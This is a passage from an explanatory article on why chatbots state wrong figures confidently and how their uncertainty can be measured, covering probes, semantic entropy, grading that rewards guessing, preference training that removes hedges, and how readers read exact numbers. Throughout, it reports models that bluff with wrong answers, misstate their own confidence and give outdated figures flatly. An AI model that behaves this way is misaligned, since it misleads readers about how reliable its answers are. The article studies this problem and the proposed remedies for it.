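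Those experiments used short answers, but Obeso and colleagues trained classifiers to find false details in long ones, including invented names, dates and citations. They asked models for answers with as many specifics as possible, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each detail as supported or not. Their simplest classifier, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. A stronger version also uses a technique called LoRA to add a small set of trainable parameters to the model.

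The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Recall is the share of false details that a method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. The last column applies that recall to the earlier answer, which had 17 right figures and three wrong ones. Every method would also flag 1.7 of the right figures on average.

| Method | AUROC, short trivia answers | AUROC, long answers | Recall, long answers | Errors found out of three |
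|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 39% | 1.2 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% | 1.9 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% | 2.2 |

With the best method, a reader would check about four figures and find about two of the three errors, which is far better than chance. This assumes that the classifier works as well on figures as on names and citations, but Obeso and colleagues do not break down their results by kind of detail.

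The labels also contain mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, the automatic marking missed 19% of the errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the correct details. Obeso and colleagues counted details without enough evidence as false, so some of the "errors" may be obscure facts that the search failed to confirm.

The researchers consider the classifiers too unreliable for everyday use. In one test, the software stopped an answer when the score for any token was too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing the number of false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

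The method is also limited for figures because it targets details that are false in themselves, while many errors link two real things incorrectly. For example, a chatbot may give the old asylum rate of £8.86, which is a real figure, for the wrong year. Obeso and colleagues' labels sometimes covered whole phrases containing such errors, but their method does not target them reliably.

Classifiers did less well in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. One trained on the model's final activations had an AUROC of 0.69, well below that of semantic entropy, and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 400 examples per dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on about 25,000 answers, which may explain much of the difference.

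Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers using a model's activations were barely better than token probability at telling correct answers from wrong ones on trivia. But on questions about misconceptions, the best classifier for each model scored 0.73 to 0.79, while token probability scored at most 0.60. Activations can therefore contain information about an error even when the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

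### Asking the chatbot how sure it is

Readers can't inspect a model's activations, but they can ask a chatbot how confident it is. The chatbot generates its reply like any other text, so it could say "95%" because that phrase commonly follows such a question, even if the number doesn't reflect anything inside the model. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method avoids this by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and recording the probability of the token for "true". In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70, about the same as entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

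A model can state almost the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on 2,487 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and stayed above 80 for both right and wrong answers. The token probabilities were also high, but they were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. They therefore contained information about whether an answer was right that was mostly missing from the stated scores.

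A low confidence score can still be informative. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 each answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. Only 13 answers across the three models received a score below 8, and eight of those were wrong. But the models gave 138 wrong answers in total, and 130 of them (94%) had a score of 8 or higher. A low score was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but a high score was little help in judging whether an answer was right.

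*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies, two of which asked for predictions. ChatGPT-3.5 expected to pick the winners of 67.1% of American football games and managed 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and managed 56.7%. In nine Oscar categories, Gemini 1.0 Ultra expected an average of 6.13 correct predictions and got exactly that. But it was poor at identifying which predictions would fail, as its confidence in individual predictions had an AUROC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

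In the other three studies, participants estimated their scores before and after the task. The tasks were to identify 20 quick sketches, answer 22 trivia questions about numbers, and answer 30 questions about sports teams, courses and shop prices at an unnamed university. Each chatbot repeated the sketch task 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times each. The AUROC column uses the confidence participants gave for each answer.

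| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| 22 number questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
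| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That is true of the sketches, where Gemini recognised fewer than one out of 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14. But on the number questions, both Claude models made better estimates after the task, although Sonnet was underconfident both before and after. People became too pessimistic and guessed that they had done worse than chance.

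The number questions are the most relevant to figures. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). The chatbots' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROC values from 0.48 to 0.65, and people did no better than chance. The questions had only two options, and their answers were deliberately hard to look up, so the results may not apply to a figure that a chatbot recalls or finds on a web page.

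Oppenheimer told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence, but the study did not test such questions. Chatbots do copy outdated figures from web pages, and these experiments provide no evidence that their confidence would be lower in those cases.

### The consistent error

These signals work best when a model is uncertain about a wrong answer, but a model that learned an outdated rate may show no uncertainty. In the earlier example with 900 old pages and 100 new ones, each answer has a 90% chance of giving the asylum rate as £8.86. If the software samples ten answers, all ten will be £8.86 about 35% of the time, and exactly nine will be about 39% of the time. Even when one answer is different, the semantic entropy is only 0.33.

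At a temperature of 0.5, a common setting in these experiments, the chance of £8.86 in each answer rises to

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 99%

and all ten answers agree about 88% of the time. The lower temperature that improved semantic entropy overall therefore makes this particular error harder to see. The signal can also point the wrong way. If the model does happen to write the current rate, £9.95, that figure has a probability of only 0.1 and looks like the mistake.

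Tan and colleagues studied such errors. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 randomly generated answers all meant the same thing. They measured how well several detectors separated correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four open models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

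| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier, tested on familiar kinds of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier, tested on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers selected the consistent errors for their lack of variation. Its score often falls below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary, which makes the wrong ones look more certain. The other signals also did worse, which is more informative because none of them compares repeated answers. Classifiers still performed clearly better than chance, so the activations probably contain some evidence of error that the answers do not.

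A false document can also lead a model to a wrong answer without making it less certain. Zhou and colleagues took questions that came with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages with plausible false information. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading a false passage, its uncertainty, calculated from its raw token scores, did not rise and was often lower than before. The researchers averaged only the most confident tokens in each answer for this comparison, so they could have missed a single doubtful token.

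Correct passages also reduced uncertainty, which was justified. High token probability after a web search may therefore mean only that the model copied the page accurately, even if the page is out of date.

Asking a different model can expose some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into a second model and trained a classifier on both models' activations. On familiar kinds of question, the classifier scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on consistent errors.

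But the 9.6% comes from trivia or science questions. Outdated figures are more likely to appear in several models' answers, because different companies train their models on many of the same pages. Several chatbots gave Full Fact the old asylum rate, so a reader who checked one of them against another could have found that they agreed.

### Errors a model could flag, and errors it could not

Whether these signals can reveal a wrong figure depends largely on how the error arose. When a model guesses the last digits of a population, the token probabilities are usually low and repeated answers vary. If old and new rates are about equally common in the training data, repeated answers will switch between them, which reveals the conflict but not which rate is current. If pages giving the old rate greatly outnumber those giving the new one, there is little sign of a conflict.

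If a rate changed after the model's cutoff, the training data contains no evidence that the old value is wrong. The model could still flag the figure as one that may change, since Fierro and colleagues found that internal representations partly reflect whether a fact is likely to change. But the same warning would apply to many figures that are still current. An error copied from a false document is harder to flag this way, since it can concern a fixed fact. To detect it, software would have to compare the document with another source, or with the answer the model gives without the document.

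Estimates of how many errors fall into each group are rough. *HACK* (2025) examined errors models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and found that between 9% and 43% of them were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. Those percentages exclude errors on facts a model never learned, so they are not shares of all errors. In the same tests, models also gave many correct answers with low certainty.

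Two of the experiments above allow another estimate. AUROC compares errors with correct answers one pair at a time, so its value for all errors is a weighted average of its values for each kind. On trivia, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.912 for Qwen2.5 7B's varying errors and 0.445 for its consistent ones. The temperature study found 0.833 for all of a Qwen model's errors on the same trivia dataset, with the same temperature and number of answers. If s is the share of errors that are consistent, then

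0.445 × s + 0.912 × (1 − s) = 0.833

and s is about 0.17, or one error in six. The studies may have used different versions of Qwen, and they graded answers differently, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower. Trivia also consists mostly of fixed facts. Consistent errors are probably more common among benefit rates and prices, where a model can learn a value thoroughly before it changes.

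The share of errors that are consistent may also grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. The study did not include the leading chatbots of 2026. If they follow the same pattern, they will give fewer wrong figures, but asking a question repeatedly will expose a smaller proportion of those that remain.

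## Why the model's doubt is missing from the text

A model's token probabilities and activations often contain some information about whether a figure is right, but its answer seldom includes that information. When a model guesses the last digits of a town's population, as in the example of 48,317, the reader can see its doubt only if it writes "about" or "I am not sure", rounds the number or leaves it out. The model writes those words, like any other tokens, only if training has made them probable at that point in the sentence.

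Pretraining does little to make a model express doubt about figures. Pages that give a benefit rate or a population usually state it flatly, because the writer had looked it up. A model trained to continue such pages will copy their wording even where it has not learned the number. Developers could correct this in post-training, when they choose which answers to reward. But they have mostly rewarded correct answers and answers that people like, and neither has taught models to express doubt.

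### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Even 48,317, with about one chance in 70 of being right, earns an average of 0.014 points. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because declining always scores 0 and at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. The same holds for models that search the web, because guessing still has a higher average score than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

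"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some invented facts, so a bluff may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

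Tests of two OpenAI models show how much this grading can hide. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as what years a certain politician was vice president. They then repeated the test but told the models to make their best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

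| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on the usual measure, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had the same instruction and GPT-5-mini guessed as freely as o4-mini, GPT-5-mini scored slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% correct.

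The last two rows show that GPT-5-mini, when told to guess, answered another 61.7% of the questions but raised its share of right answers by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, only about 9% of these extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. The model could therefore tell, to a useful degree, which questions it would get wrong, but it lost marks for declining to answer.

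Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores influence developers' choices of data, methods and models throughout a project, so developers can make a chatbot prone to guessing without intending to. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two grading schemes to measure the effect.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The alternative that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The test's designer picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

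p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%. The later version gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
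| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1.4% (the guess at 48,317) | 0.014 | −2.94 |

We can apply the same rule to each figure in the earlier answer, which had 17 right figures and three wrong ones. Under the usual grading, which has no penalty, stating all 20 earns 17 points and leaving out the five doubtful ones earns 15, so the answer with three hidden errors scores higher. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong figure, stating all 20 earns 17 − 9 = 8, while leaving out the five still earns 15.

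A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but it does not prevent consistent errors, because it cannot lower a model's confidence in something it has learned thoroughly. If a model assigns a 90% probability to the old asylum rate of £8.86 being right, then by that estimate, stating the figure gains 0.6 points on average.

### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested how grading affects a simple method of reducing errors. A model answers each question twice and then checks whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it declines to answer. The table shows SimpleQA results for four leading models of late 2025, with the shares of wrong and missing answers calculated from the published scores.

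| Model | Right, wrong, no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers from all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the check improved every model's score. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

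Before anyone added the check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. The experiment was not a controlled comparison of the four models, but the difference is large enough that readers cannot assume all chatbots are equally likely to guess.

Stating the penalty in the question changed the models' behaviour even without the check. When models were told that declining would receive half the credit of a right answer, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty, Grok 4's score on that scale rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. A reader could add a similar sentence to a question, but it would not be enough where errors have serious consequences. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models still guessed so often without the check that they scored below zero, and each would have done better by declining every question.

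Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the usual tests have an advantage, because real users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. The right threshold also depends on the use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong load limit for a lift. Their scheme has only three outcomes, so it gives no credit for an answer like "about 48,000", or for a sentence that states one figure firmly and marks another as doubtful.

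### Raters who prefer plain answers

Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot learns to leave them out.

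Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect by putting 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, made by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, 65% did, but the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. These phrases gave some indication of whether an answer was right. Answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with phrases such as "maybe" and 25% for random guessing.

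The researchers then compared earlier and later versions of the same models. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions with it expressed certainty more often. The intermediate version in the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI had trained on example answers but not on preferences, also expressed doubt more often. This suggests that preference training caused the change.

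Scores from an open reward model built by the OpenAssistant project fit this explanation. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The preference for plain statements over doubt was much weaker in the human ratings used to train it, where expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Raters also slightly preferred plain text to text with expressions of certainty, so they favored answers with no comment on certainty at all, which is close to uniform presentation.

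The ratings do not prove that people object to doubt itself. In the same study, hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones, so raters may sometimes have rejected them because they were wrong. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise hedging, even where the doubt is justified. The reward models companies use today may also differ from this small public one.

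OpenAI found that GPT-4's token probabilities became less well calibrated after post-training. This is a separate issue from preference training, because OpenAI measured the model's probabilities and not its wording. Some loss of calibration may be desirable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids hallucinations should no longer match the statistics of its training text, and so should be poorly calibrated in the sense their theorem uses. Post-training also does not inevitably make models reluctant to admit ignorance, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 had both been through it and declined to answer many questions.

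### Whether hedges match the model's own doubt

A chatbot that hedges helps the reader only if it hedges the right figures. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured how well a model's wording matches its own uncertainty. They split an answer into separate claims and give each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that someone would give the claim judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. The faithfulness of an answer with n claims is

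faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

so it falls when the model states a doubtful claim flatly and also when it hedges a claim it is sure of.

Suppose an answer contains three figures from the earlier examples. The decisiveness and confidence scores here are invented.

| Figure | Confidence | Decisiveness, all stated flatly | Decisiveness, population hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
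| Refugee Convention, 1951 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Town population, 48,317 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Weekly asylum rate, £8.86 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness of the answer | | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The second version is nearly perfect by this measure and shows readers that the population is a guess. But it still gives the outdated rate without a hedge, because the model's uncertainty about that rate is low.

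Averaging faithfulness over many answers can give a high score to a model that never hedges. If its average confidence is 0.8, its average faithfulness will also be 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. The researchers tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries.

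| Instruction to the model | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Unless told to hedge, the models never did, even when they gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. When told to hedge, they sometimes did, but often in the wrong places. The best result, 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, fell to 0.53 when the researchers added examples of good hedging, so the gain was unreliable.

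The score in the second row can't show whether rounding reduced the number of doubtful claims. Being less specific is often the best response to doubt about a figure, and the model's confidence in "about 48,000" might be high. But a model that rounds its doubtful figures and states the results without hedging would still score about 0.5, because the groups have equal weight however few doubtful claims remain.

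*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten datasets. Most models still matched their wording to their confidence poorly, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. The paper also compared automatic decisiveness scores with people's ratings of hedging phrases. The correlation was only 0.21 for the 2024 scoring procedure and 0.67 for the new one. The 2024 study's exact scores are therefore doubtful for answers that contained hedges. Its main finding is safer, because it is easy to see when an answer contains no hedge.

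One remedy is to have a model write prompts that tell another model to reflect on how sure it is and to say so in its answer. The prompts draw on research into how people monitor their own thinking. This method requires no training and no access to the model's internal workings. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred its results to those of a simple request to hedge.

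Liu and colleagues also found that methods for aligning confidence with accuracy can make faithfulness worse. The two goals conflict whenever a model is confidently wrong. If training taught a model to hedge £8.86, its faithfulness score would fall because the hedge would not match its consistent answers, but the reader would be better off. Faithfulness is a useful test of whether a model's text expresses its doubt, but it should not be the only goal.

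*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the question to models that work through a problem before answering, which most earlier studies of stated confidence left out. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the same formula to each sentence. This is too coarse for many figures, because one sentence can contain both a treaty date and a benefit rate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the overview of uncertainty methods, still describes stated confidence as often too high.

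### How often current models decline to answer

The strongest evidence against uniform presentation comes from tests that let a model decline to answer. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched one called AA-Omniscience, which covers law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 0, giving a net score between −100 and 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

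In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' test with a net score of 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 11%.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
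|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or answered in part | 37% | 10% |
| Right when it gave a full answer | 93% | 76% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

(The percentages are rounded, and the last row assumes that a larger penalty would not have changed the answers.) Fable leads if the grading doesn't penalize errors, but Carbon leads by a wide margin if the penalty makes an answer worth giving only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

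About 7% of Carbon's full answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's, so an equally flat statement is more likely to be wrong when it comes from Fable. When Fable did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time. Both models appeared in 2026, so some of the newest chatbots still guess, though at least one rarely does on this test.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a reason to trust a model's knowledge. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model and could achieve that by declining almost every question it did not know the answer to. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but it is not among the top three by net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

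These results seem to conflict with the Open Data Institute's finding that chatbots attempted every question about public services and rarely said they did not know, but that test included small and older models, and its questions often called for explanations rather than a single fact. A model that declines a question about a single fact may still include a doubtful figure in a longer explanation, where it does not have to choose between stating the figure and saying "I don't know". AA-Omniscience does not measure whether a model tells the reader which figures in a long answer are doubtful and which are firm, which the reader needs to know.

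OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, call this ranking vague. It does not determine when a model should decline to answer. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, declining could be worth 0.01 or 0.99 and still fit the ranking. At 0.01, a model should state any figure with more than a 1% chance of being right, while at 0.99 it should stay silent unless it is almost certain. A net score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, sets a definite threshold of 50%. That is low for a benefit claim, where a reader would hardly accept a payment figure that was as likely to be wrong as right.

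### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also keep the doubtful answer and reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues on training models to reason about their uncertainty. A simple reward of this kind uses the squared gap from the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

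p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so a more likely answer still earns more than a less likely one, and the model has no reason to choose a bad answer just because it can be sure that it is bad.

For the guess at 48,317, p is 0.014. Under ordinary grading, the guess scores 0.014 on average whether the model sounds certain or doubtful. Under this reward, it averages −0.972 if the model states 100% confidence and just above zero if it states 1.4%. A penalty for errors would lead the model to withhold the guess, but this reward leads it to give the guess and label it as one.

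Averaged over many figures, this reward equals the share that are right minus the Brier score, so it also favours giving lower confidence to the figures that are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier answer with 20 figures, flagging the five doubtful ones would earn 0.0675 more per figure than giving all of them 85% confidence. That gain is small compared with the full point for getting a figure right, so a developer who wants good flags might have to give the confidence term more weight.

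Such a reward is only as accurate as the grader's answers. If the grader's list still gives the asylum rate as £8.86, training will make the model more confident in the old figure. If the list is current, training can teach the model to doubt some answers it gives consistently, which methods based on agreement between answers cannot do.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a set of prompts repeatedly, add hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" according to how well the answers agree, and train the model on the results. This requires no list of correct answers. They report that the model learns to hedge without changing which answers it tends to give, and that the method also works with numerical confidence. But it would not teach a model to hedge an outdated rate that the model gives consistently.

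Other researchers have changed where the reward comes from. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes one method that bases the reward on a simulated reader and another that adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simulated reader suits the problem well in principle, because a hedge is meant to change what someone believes.

A chatbot that states its confidence accurately can sound odd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of one saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. They also argue that withholding an answer with very low confidence may be better than giving it with a warning, since some users ignore warnings.

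The commercial objection to hedging is that users prefer direct answers, so a company that adds hedges may lose them to a competitor that does not. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues studied give this some support, but they come from a period when models hedged poorly. Misplaced hedges take time to read and give no useful information, so people could reasonably dislike them and still welcome accurate ones. The preference for MetaFaith's answers is encouraging but does not settle the question, because the judges compared them with other answers from a prompt that asked for hedges, not with plain answers. A fair test would let people use both a hedging chatbot and a plain one long enough to discover which figures were wrong.

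Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against doubt and adding more hedged answers to the data. They also recommend that a model hedge without being asked and use plain statements only when it is confident, so that a plain statement would be a sign of confidence.

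## How readers decide which figures to believe

Readers cannot see a model's token probabilities, so they judge a figure by how it looks and by what they remember of the chatbot's earlier answers. They may take an exact number as a sign that someone looked it up, a full explanation as a sign of understanding, and a run of correct answers as a reason to trust the next one. These are sensible ways to judge people, but a chatbot's answer may show the same signs without the knowledge they suggest.

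### Exact numbers

If a colleague says 40 people came to a meeting, you won't be surprised to learn there were 38, but if she says 43, you will assume she counted. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by proposing that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) summarises his four maxims. Speakers should say only what they know to be true (quality), give as much detail as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation) and avoid needless complexity (manner). A speaker who follows these maxims will say "43" only if she knows the number and thinks the exact count matters, so the listener can infer from her choice of number how much she knows.

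Round numbers have a looser meaning than other numbers. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* shows that speakers' preference for short expressions, or for values that stand out on a scale, is enough to explain this, without assuming that listeners favour approximate readings in general. Someone who means "roughly a hundred" has a good reason to say "one hundred" and no reason to say "ninety-seven", so a listener who hears "ninety-seven" can take it literally.

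Zhang and Schwarz tested whether people infer that an estimate is more precise when it is given in smaller units. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The unit also affected choices in another study, in which 84 people had to rent a satellite navigation device for a 90-minute hike. When the cheaper device's battery life was given as "up to 120 minutes", 57% chose it, but only 26% did when it was given as "up to 2 hours".

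The effect depended on who was speaking. The table combines one of these studies (128 participants) with one from Zhang and Schwarz's *The power of precise numbers* (2013; 112 participants).

| Statement | Source of the statement | What participants estimated | Coarse or round version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new car will appear in "2 years" or "104 weeks" | The carmaker's chief research officer | Length of any delay | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
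| The same | A rumour on a fan website | Length of any delay | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |
| A DVD drive sells for "$30" or "$29.75" | The retailer | How far the retailer's own cost is below the price | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| The same | A computer program that averages three shops' prices | How far the retailer's own cost is below the price | $7.60 | $8.10 |

An exact number clearly influenced people's estimates when it came from a well-informed person. The evidence that this influence disappears for other sources is less firm. People still estimated a shorter delay when the fan website gave "104 weeks" instead of "2 years", and the difference between the two sources fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence was clearer in a third study. People thought a power company with a reputation for honesty was more likely to finish close to its deadline when it promised to restore electricity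 within "96 hours" instead of "4 days". The wording made no difference when the company had a record of falsifying its accounts.

The DVD drive result is the main evidence against applying this research to chatbots. If readers treat a chatbot as a computer program, extra digits may not impress them. But the program in the experiment reported an average of three prices, which is seldom round, so participants had a reason to ignore the cents whoever did the calculation. The program also only displayed a message about fetching prices before it gave the average, whereas a chatbot answers questions in full sentences. Readers may treat a chatbot more like the retailer than the program, but settling this would require repeating the experiment with a chatbot.

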